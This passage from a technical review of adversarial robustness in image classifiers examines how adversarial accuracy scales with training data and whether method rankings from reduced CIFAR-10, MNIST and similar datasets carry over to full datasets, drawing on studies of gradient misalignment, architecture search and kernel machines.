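The first two are too lenient, since these standard models are smaller and had no extra images. The last is too strict, because the best standard models have other architectures and were often trained on huge outside datasets. Bunzel's list shows 99.50% even among models without extra data, but it relies on a label he says may be unreliable. A loss of about three points seems a reasonable guess, much less than the 7.9 points in Raghunathan and colleagues' 2019 example.

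With an L2 budget of 0.5, the most robust model has 95.51% clean accuracy, 0.17 points above its substitute. That difference is only 17 test images, and the substitute is a smaller, older network, so the result is not good evidence that robustness no longer lowers clean accuracy at this budget.

### Pretrained models as observational evidence

Across the 36 pretrained models studied by Zimmerli and colleagues, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, but other differences between the models were not controlled. The amount of data and network size were correlated (0.59), and when the study fitted both factors together, the reduction associated with data fell to 0.46 points. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a 12.5-point reduction.

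The fit still ignores the other differences between the models, so it does not show that data hardly matter. DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million carefully selected images, nearly matched or beat models trained on about 155 times as much data. Among the CLIP models, which learn from images and captions, more training data almost always meant more robustness when the architecture was the same. That comparison is closer to a controlled experiment and agrees with the subset experiments.

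### How the two forecasts have held up

Adversarial accuracy kept rising with data beyond the original training set, but apparently more slowly than it rose as subsets grew to the full set. The table gives the results in percentage points per doubling of the training set.

| Comparison | Training images | Adversarial accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real images (Zhai and colleagues) | 5,000 to 50,000 | 30.5% to 50.0% | 5.9 |
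| SVHN, extra real images (Carmon and colleagues) | 73,000 to 604,000 | 75.3% to 86.4% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 50,000 to 550,000 | 53.1% to 59.5% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images (Sehwag and colleagues) | 50,000 to 10 million | 53.1% to 60.6% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images and much larger networks (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 50,000 to 300 million | 53.1% to 73.7% | 1.6 |

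The first two rows use PGD and the others use AutoAttack, and the networks and budgets also differ, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Extrapolating from subsets correctly shows that accuracy rises with more data, but greatly overestimates the gain. Extending the line from the first row to 300 million images would give an accuracy above 100%.

It is unclear how much of the slowdown comes from the added images. The curve may be flattening as it approaches a limit, as Prach and Lampert's S-shape suggests. But the images added to CIFAR-10 were either those a classifier scored as most typical or the output of a generator trained only on the original 50,000. On SVHN, where the extra images were real, the gain per doubling was about twice as large as with unlabelled photographs on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 photographs might therefore have kept the curve steeper for longer.

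Adding either unlabelled photographs or generated images reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, which supports the forecast that more data would shrink this loss. However, larger networks account for some unknown part of the improvement since 2021, and the only case in which the loss almost disappeared used two classes, artificial images and a weak attack. None of these results rules out a permanent loss of one or two percentage points on CIFAR-10. Testing for one would require training the same large network with both standard and adversarial training on the same images, at several dataset sizes from 50,000 to hundreds of millions.

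## Whether conclusions from a reduced dataset hold on the full one or on another dataset

People rarely care about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for their own sake. They run an experiment on a reduced dataset to learn something about the full one, or about images in general. Four kinds of conclusion might carry over:

- the direction of an effect, such as whether adversarial accuracy rises as the training set grows
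- its size, such as the number of points gained per doubling
- the order of several methods, from best to worst
- the best hyperparameters for one method

The direction of an effect usually carries over to a different dataset better than its size does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial accuracy kept rising with more data, but the gain per doubling fell from about six points within the dataset to one or two when data was added beyond it. The ranking of methods depends on effect sizes, because two methods that both improve with data can swap places if one improves faster. The same is true of choosing hyperparameters, which requires ranking the settings of a single method.

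### An architecture search on both versions of CIFAR-10

Operiano and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on the full and reduced versions of CIFAR-10. They wanted networks that resist transferred attacks from a known reference network. They gave the reference network standard training, and then trained each new network with the loss

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell_{\text{new}}(x_i),\ \nabla_x\ell_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big),$$

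where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ are the losses of the two networks on one image. The second term, called gradient misalignment, is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An evolutionary search also varied the architecture. Over 50 generations it altered four or five candidate networks, trained the altered copies with this loss, and kept those that did better.

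Each cell below gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy on images that PGD had altered to fool the reference network.

| Dataset | Reference network | Same architecture, misaligned | Evolved architecture, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIFAR-10 | 78.40% / 23.10% | 80.82% / 42.90% | 81.09% / 54.12% |
| Full MNIST | 97.71% / 87.90% | 97.73% / 95.50% | 99.10% / 98.10% |
| Full KMNIST | 95.69% / 75.80% | 96.06% / 89.10% | 97.51% / 94.40% |
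| Reduced CIFAR-10 | 50.00% / 8.80% | 53.40% / 63.06% | 57.80% / 63.17% |
| Reduced MNIST | 93.20% / 63.40% | 92.30% / 77.00% | 89.10% / 84.50% |
| Reduced Fashion-MNIST | 88.90% / 51.20% | 85.90% / 82.90% | 87.00% / 81.90% |
| Reduced KMNIST | 85.40% / 56.90% | 86.80% / 83.50% | 86.60% / 83.70% |

On reduced CIFAR-10, both misaligned networks classified more images correctly after the attack than before it. Operiano and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and consider it specific to reduced datasets because it didn't happen on the full dataset.

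A worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, but the attacker here worked on the reference network and never looked at the network under test. Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance $\varepsilon$ along the reference network's gradient. To a first approximation, the loss of the new network then changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell_{\text{new}}\|_2\,\cos(\nabla_x\ell_{\text{new}},\nabla_x\ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

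Training with gradient misalignment pushes the cosine below zero, so the attack can lower the new network's loss. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, a gradient of length 3 and a cosine of −0.2, the loss falls by 0.3. If the loss was 0.8 before the attack, the probability of the correct class rises from 45% to 61%, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. On reduced CIFAR-10, the attack must have corrected the evolved network's answers in this way on at least 54 of the 1,000 test images.

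It is less clear that the cause is the size of the dataset. Let $a$ be the clean accuracy, $b$ the share of correctly classified images that the attack spoils, and $r$ the share of misclassified images that it repairs. Accuracy after the attack is then

$$a(1-b)+(1-a)\,r,$$

which exceeds $a$ only if $r/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. At 57.8% clean accuracy, the attack has to repair misclassified images at about 1.4 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. At 81.1%, the clean accuracy on full CIFAR-10, it would need 4.3 times the rate, and at 89.1%, as on reduced MNIST, 8.2 times.

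Operiano and colleagues report that the attack spoiled 16.1% of the images that both the reference network and the evolved network had classified correctly. Taking this as $b$, the attack repaired about 35% of the misclassified images. If both rates had stayed the same on full CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack would have been 75%, well below the clean accuracy of 81%. The strange result would therefore have disappeared on the full dataset merely because clean accuracy was higher. It also did not appear on the other three reduced datasets, where clean accuracy was well above 80%. It is better described as a result that can occur with any inaccurate network under a transferred attack, and reducing CIFAR-10 is one way to get an inaccurate network.

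None of the figures for the misaligned networks measures worst-case adversarial accuracy, because the paper reports no attack computed on those networks themselves. Their training loss does nothing to protect them from such an attack. The attack used also looks mild. The paper gives no perturbation budget, but the MNIST reference network kept 87.9% accuracy when attacked directly, whereas the network with standard training in Mądry and colleagues' study kept 6.4% after a single step at the usual MNIST budget.

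### Which of its conclusions carried over

Gradient misalignment raised accuracy under the attack on all seven datasets, so the direction of the effect carried over. The table exaggerates its size, because the attack was made for the reference network and so hurts that network most. On full CIFAR-10, Operiano and colleagues also transferred attacks from four other standard networks. The reference network kept 37–44% accuracy under those attacks, its misaligned copy 47–52%, and the evolved network 54–55%. Misalignment alone therefore raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points under the transferred attacks, instead of 20.

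The benefit of the evolved architecture carried over less well from the full datasets to the reduced ones. Compared with the misaligned reference architecture, it added 11.2 points of accuracy under attack on full CIFAR-10, 2.6 on full MNIST and 5.3 on full KMNIST. On the reduced datasets it added 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.2 on KMNIST and 7.5 on MNIST, and lost 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. Of the reduced-dataset differences, only the one on MNIST is clearly larger than the noise of a 1,000-image test. The evolved network had the highest clean accuracy of the three networks on full MNIST but the lowest on reduced MNIST.

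The rule for choosing networks may explain part of this. The search scored each candidate by its clean accuracy or its accuracy under attack, whichever was lower. On full CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was lower, and the evolved network improved most on that measure. On the reduced version, clean accuracy was lower, and the evolved network gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy and almost nothing under attack. If the candidates behaved like the finished networks, the search was selecting for accuracy under attack on the full dataset and for clean accuracy on the reduced one.

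The switch to a smaller reference network on the reduced datasets also makes the comparison hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack falls from 63% to 54% with five times as much data, but the attacks came from different networks, so the drop may not be due to the extra data. Operiano and colleagues also adjusted $\lambda$ for each dataset, because too large a value keeps the network from learning the labels, so they did not expect its value to transfer.

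Even the choice of attack changed the order on reduced CIFAR-10. A second hand-designed network with misalignment was the easiest to fool under L-infinity PGD, at 30% of images, and the hardest to fool under FGSM, at 54%, compared with 60% for the better evolved network. (They had raised the FGSM budget to make that attack stronger.)

### Crossing curves

Even when accuracy is measured correctly, the best method on a reduced dataset may not be the best on the full one. Suppose method A has 30% adversarial accuracy with 5,000 training images and gains 3 percentage points each time the training set doubles, while method B has 27% and gains 5. With 20,000 images, B would be ahead, at 37% to A's 36%.

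| Training images | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 27.0% | 22.0% | 5.0 points |
| 5,000 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 33.0% | 32.0% | 1.0 point |
| 20,000 | 36.0% | 37.0% | −1.0 point |
| 50,000 | 40.0% | 43.6% | −3.6 points |

A's lead shrinks by 2 points per doubling, so it lasts for one and a half doublings after 5,000 images. The curves cross at

$$5{,}000\times2^{(30-27)/(5-3)}\approx14{,}100$$

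images. Repeating the experiment at 5,000 would not reveal this. Ten runs of each method would only make a researcher more certain that A is ahead.

If runs at 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images gave leads of 5, 3 and 1 points, the trend would be a clear warning that the lead may not hold on the full dataset. Two sizes are enough to estimate the slope, but a third is needed to check whether the lead changes at a steady rate.

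Three measurements may not be enough to predict which method will lead at 50,000 images. Suppose each measured lead has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent. A straight line fitted to the three leads predicts that B will be 3.6 points ahead at 50,000 images, but the 95% interval is ±4.7 points, so A might still be ahead. With a fourth measurement at 20,000 images, the interval shrinks to ±2.7 points and no longer includes a lead for A. Both predictions assume that the trend stays linear, which becomes doubtful as either method approaches its maximum accuracy.

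A similar crossing occurs in the pruned CIFAR-10 sets of Li and colleagues. With one of their selection rules, TRADES led MART by 8 points under PGD on a tenth of the images but trailed it by 0.8 on the full dataset. With their other rule, MART led from the start. The reversal that Clarysse and colleagues found under mask attacks is another crossing, between standard and adversarial training.

### Rank correlation

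With more than two methods, a rank correlation summarises how well the order at one size matches the order at another. Rank $k$ methods by their accuracy on the reduced dataset and again on the full one, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. If there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's coefficient is instead the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

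If the example also had three weaker methods, C, D and E, with 25%, 24% and 20% accuracy at 5,000 images and gains of 4, 3 and 3 points per doubling, they would reach 38.3%, 34.0% and 30.0% at 50,000. The order would change from A, B, C, D, E to B, A, C, D, E, so $\sum d_i^2=2$, $\rho=0.9$ and Kendall's coefficient is 0.8. Both coefficients are high even though the best method on the reduced dataset is not the best on the full one. A high coefficient may mostly reflect agreement about which methods are bad, so it helps to report how much accuracy one would lose by choosing the method that did best on the reduced dataset.

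The coefficient also means little when only a few methods are ranked. Operiano and colleagues' three networks ranked the same under attack on full and reduced CIFAR-10, but two unrelated rankings of three methods have a one-in-six chance of being identical, so this is very weak evidence that rankings on the reduced dataset hold on the full one.

### Measured agreement for clean accuracy

Researchers who search for network architectures have a strong reason to measure this agreement, because they train many networks and only need to know which is best. In *Data Proxy Generation for Fast and Efficient Neural Architecture Search*, Park (2019) trained 12 variants of ResNet-20 and 12 of EfficientNet, a deeper design, on all of CIFAR-10 and on random subsets of it. Park's "correlation score" compares the networks' accuracies rather than their ranks. The rank correlations and the last two columns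 below were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Networks | Random images | Park's correlation | Spearman's $\rho$ | Place of the true best on the subset | Loss from choosing the subset's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 variants | 5,000 | 0.976 | 0.97 | 1st | none |
| ResNet-20 variants | 2,500 | 0.922 | 0.88 | 4th | 0.3 points |
| EfficientNet variants | 5,000 | 0.171 | 0.29 | 7th | 0.5 points |

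The same 10% of CIFAR-10 was therefore an excellent guide to the ranking of the ResNets but a poor one for the EfficientNets. Park suspects that a network as deep as EfficientNet doesn't train well from scratch on CIFAR-10. The EfficientNet variants also spanned only 2.9 points on the full dataset, compared with 8.0 for the ResNets, and small differences make a ranking easier to change. They also limit the loss from choosing the wrong variant, which was half a point for the EfficientNets, compared with an average of 1.4 points for a random choice.

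Park also proposed selecting images instead of drawing them at random, favouring training images similar to those that a large network classifies correctly and a small one misclassifies. Using these subsets identified the true best network in all three cases and raised the correlation for EfficientNet to 0.612. But both networks must first be trained on the full dataset, so the method helps with a long search but not when data is scarce.

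Comparing hyperparameters seems to require somewhat larger subsets. *ASP* (2023) ranked 36 combinations of learning rate, momentum, label smoothing and image flipping on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. The rankings agreed more closely with those from the full dataset as the subsets grew, levelling off at about 30% of the images. However, the settings covered a narrow range, with learning rates from 0.05 to 0.2 and a fixed weight decay. Brigato and colleagues gained 12 points on 500 images by moving well away from the usual learning rate and weight decay, so the best settings overall may still differ between a subset and the full dataset even when rankings agree within a narrow range.

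Much smaller training sets can still be used to rank networks that differ a lot. *Data-to-Model Distillation* (2024) trains 720 small convolutional networks on 500 images, either random or distilled, and compares them with the same networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. It reports that every method tried ranked the networks reliably. *DataDAM* (2023) repeats the comparison among only the best 144 networks, which is a more useful test because the worst networks are easy to rule out anyway.

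### Adversarial accuracy

All of these studies measured clean accuracy. No study seems to have measured how closely the ranking of methods by adversarial accuracy on a reduced dataset matches their ranking on the full one. This is a large gap because researchers often use reduced datasets to compare defences.

The closest evidence compares different datasets at full size. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images. They used three seeds, a budget of 8/255, and about 107,000 GPU hours. The architectures ranked similarly by average adversarial accuracy on all three datasets, and they suggest searching for robust architectures on a small dataset before moving to a larger one.

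They also compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), a benchmark that attacks the same architectures after standard training. Here are some of the Spearman coefficients with PGD accuracy after adversarial training:

| Measure used to rank the architectures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 |
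| PGD accuracy after standard training | 0.382 |

A researcher choosing an architecture for adversarial training would therefore learn much more from the clean accuracy of networks given standard training than from their accuracy under attack. Without adversarial training, nearly every network fails against PGD at 8/255, and the small differences between them barely help predict which architecture will be best after adversarial training.

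This suggests an indirect argument for reduced datasets. If clean accuracy on a subset has a rank correlation of 0.97 with clean accuracy on the full dataset, and that in turn has a correlation of 0.97 with adversarial accuracy, then the first and the last must have a correlation of at least

$$0.97^2-(1-0.97^2)\approx0.88.$$

But the two figures of 0.97 come from different sets of networks, and Park's EfficientNet result shows how low the first figure can be. The argument also applies only to architectures trained with the same recipe. Defences often raise adversarial accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, so they cannot be ranked by clean accuracy.

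Wu and colleagues found that, even for architectures, the clean and adversarial rankings differed among strong ones, though they matched well among weak ones. This made little practical difference. Their best search algorithm found networks that averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD when it was given PGD accuracy, and 47.8% when it was given only clean accuracy. The best architecture of all had 48.2%.

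### The thresholding layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one dataset to another. The thresholding layer of Schmidt and colleagues greatly reduced the training data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

A CIFAR-10 pixel value of 100 is 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, the first of the layer's two filters subtracts 0.031 and outputs 0.361. The attacker can move this output anywhere between 0.329 and 0.392, so the whole change passes through. On a black MNIST pixel, the filters block the change. The second filter outputs 0 for the CIFAR-10 pixel throughout this range, so it gives the network no information.

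The Bernoulli model predicts this difference, so someone could have foreseen it from a histogram of pixel values. Few defences have such a clear explanation of which images they work on.

A reduced MNIST would probably exaggerate the layer's benefit even more than the full one does. The original network is more likely to learn the same filters when it has more images, so building them in should help most on small subsets. A researcher who tested only on a few thousand MNIST digits could overestimate the benefit on full MNIST and be wrong about whether the layer helps on photographs at all.

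### Kernel machines on five datasets

Yadav and colleagues tested whether kernel machines, an older kind of classifier, are naturally more robust than neural networks. A kernel machine scores a new image $x$ by its similarity to every training image $x_i$,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iK(x,x_i),$$

where training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The similarity $K$ shrinks as the distance between the images grows, for example $e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2/\sigma}$ for the Laplacian kernel. The study compares datasets and does not vary the number of training images, so it is evidence about transfer between datasets only.

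The table gives their results for three models with standard training, under L-infinity attacks. The kernel machine uses the Laplacian kernel and squared error, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the Wide ResNet is a much larger one.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | kernel machine | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 11.7% |
| | LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
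| | Wide ResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| KMNIST | kernel machine | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 35.5% |
| | LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 17.6% |
| | Wide ResNet | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 1.0% |
| QMNIST | kernel machine | 98.2% | 96.5% | 89.6% | 61.8% |
| | LeNet | 98.9% | 96.4% | 79.7% | 35.5% |
| | Wide ResNet | 99.5% | 98.3% | 75.9% | 1.7% |

At 8/255, the ranking on Fashion-MNIST is the exact reverse of that on KMNIST, although the two datasets have the same format and number of training images. At 32/255, the kernel machine ranks first on all three datasets.

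The same budget is a much harder test on Fashion-MNIST, so it helps to compare the datasets at budgets that reduce accuracy by similar amounts. LeNet loses about half its clean accuracy at roughly 5/255 on Fashion-MNIST, and somewhere between 20/255 and 32/255 on the other two. Around those budgets, the kernel machine ranks first, LeNet second and the Wide ResNet last on every dataset. The order therefore carries over quite well when the attacks are matched in difficulty, but not at all when they use the same $\varepsilon$.

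The most striking figures come from kernel logistic regression, which replaces squared error with cross-entropy. On KMNIST, under a perturbation budget of 40/255, a Gaussian-kernel model kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%. But the LeNet was trained with a budget of only 16/255, so this comparison tests it far outside its training range.

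The attacks also leave some doubt. Yadav and colleagues used PGD and one of AutoAttack's two PGD variants, both with cross-entropy loss, which can make them fail when gradients vanish. They checked the results with an attack that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. It was weaker than PGD on most models, which is reassuring. But on a random-feature approximation to the Laplacian kernel, it lowered KMNIST accuracy at 8/255 from 84.6% to 30.1%. They acknowledge that these attacks were developed for neural networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, although they think this unlikely.

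### Where the kernel advantage weakens

On SVHN, the Laplacian kernel machine was only about as robust as a fully connected network. The best model was a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns which combinations of pixels matter. Learning features raised clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%, but lowered adversarial accuracy from 34.4% to 21.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The accuracy curves with and without feature learning cross between 2/255 and 4/255.

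On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues ran no ten-class experiment. They tested five two-class problems: airplane against frog, airplane against horse, automobile against cat, deer against truck, and dog against ship. In four of the five, kernel machines beat fully connected networks, by up to four points. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest advantage in a two-class problem had been 70 points. Against LeNet, the kernel machines were about equal under L2 attacks and less robust under L-infinity attacks. (The paper also describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, which contradicts its own comparison with LeNet.)

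All five problems pair an animal with a vehicle, so none tests whether a model can tell a cat from a dog. Removing classes is another way to reduce a dataset, and it changes the task. Park also kept only 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, because the networks failed to train on 50 images per class. A method that does well with fewer classes can still fail on the full dataset, where it has to make finer distinctions.

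The weakening is not surprising, since kernel machines compare whole images by pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a colour photograph shows. Yadav and colleagues list the simplicity of their datasets as a limitation and recommend kernel machines as a lightweight alternative for such simple tasks. On those tasks, kernel machines have a large advantage over networks with standard training, but it would be a mistake to expect the same advantage on CIFAR-10.

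Their hyperparameters did not transfer reliably either. Strong regularisation improved robustness to large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. A smoother kernel lowered adversarial accuracy on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, but had no clear effect on Fashion-MNIST.

Some datasets also separate methods better than others. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019) compares the clean accuracy of 40 random architectures and five designed ones on SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It concludes that a random architecture is less likely to be a good one on CIFAR-100. If almost every method does well on a benchmark, their ranking there is mostly noise and a poor guide to their ranking on another dataset.

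### When a reduced benchmark is worth using

The strongest reason to use a reduced dataset is that it saves computing time and memory. Wu and colleagues needed nearly 12,000 processor hours for one seed on one dataset. Training on a tenth of the images for the same number of epochs would take about a tenth of that. Kernel methods can gain even more, because a full table of similarities between $n$ training images has $n^2$ entries. At four bytes per entry, the table takes up about 14 gigabytes for 60,000 images and 0.14 gigabytes for 6,000. Yadav and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train one ten-class kernel machine adversarially, compared with 15 minutes for a fully connected network, so repeating the kernel run many times on the full data would be impractical.

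Training on a reduced dataset takes less compute, so a researcher can draw several subsets, use several seeds, retune every method and attack each test image more thoroughly. A smaller test set also makes it practical to run exhaustive attacks, such as Clarysse and colleagues' mask search, on more models. A careful result from 5,000 training images may be more informative than a single badly tuned run on 50,000, provided that the conclusion is about training on 5,000 images.

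For a conclusion about the full dataset, it is usually safer to use the reduced one only for screening. Suppose there are 20 defences. Training all of them on 5,000 images takes about as much computation as two full runs, and training the best four on all 50,000 images takes four more, for a total of six instead of 20. In Park's experiments, a shortlist of four would have included the true best ResNet at both subset sizes. For the EfficientNets, the shortlist would have needed seven of the twelve to include the best one.

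Screening at a second size takes little extra compute and gives some protection against crossing curves. Running the 20 defences on 2,500 images as well would add as much compute as one full run. Any defence that improves unusually fast between 2,500 and 5,000 images could then join the shortlist, even if it is still behind at 5,000.
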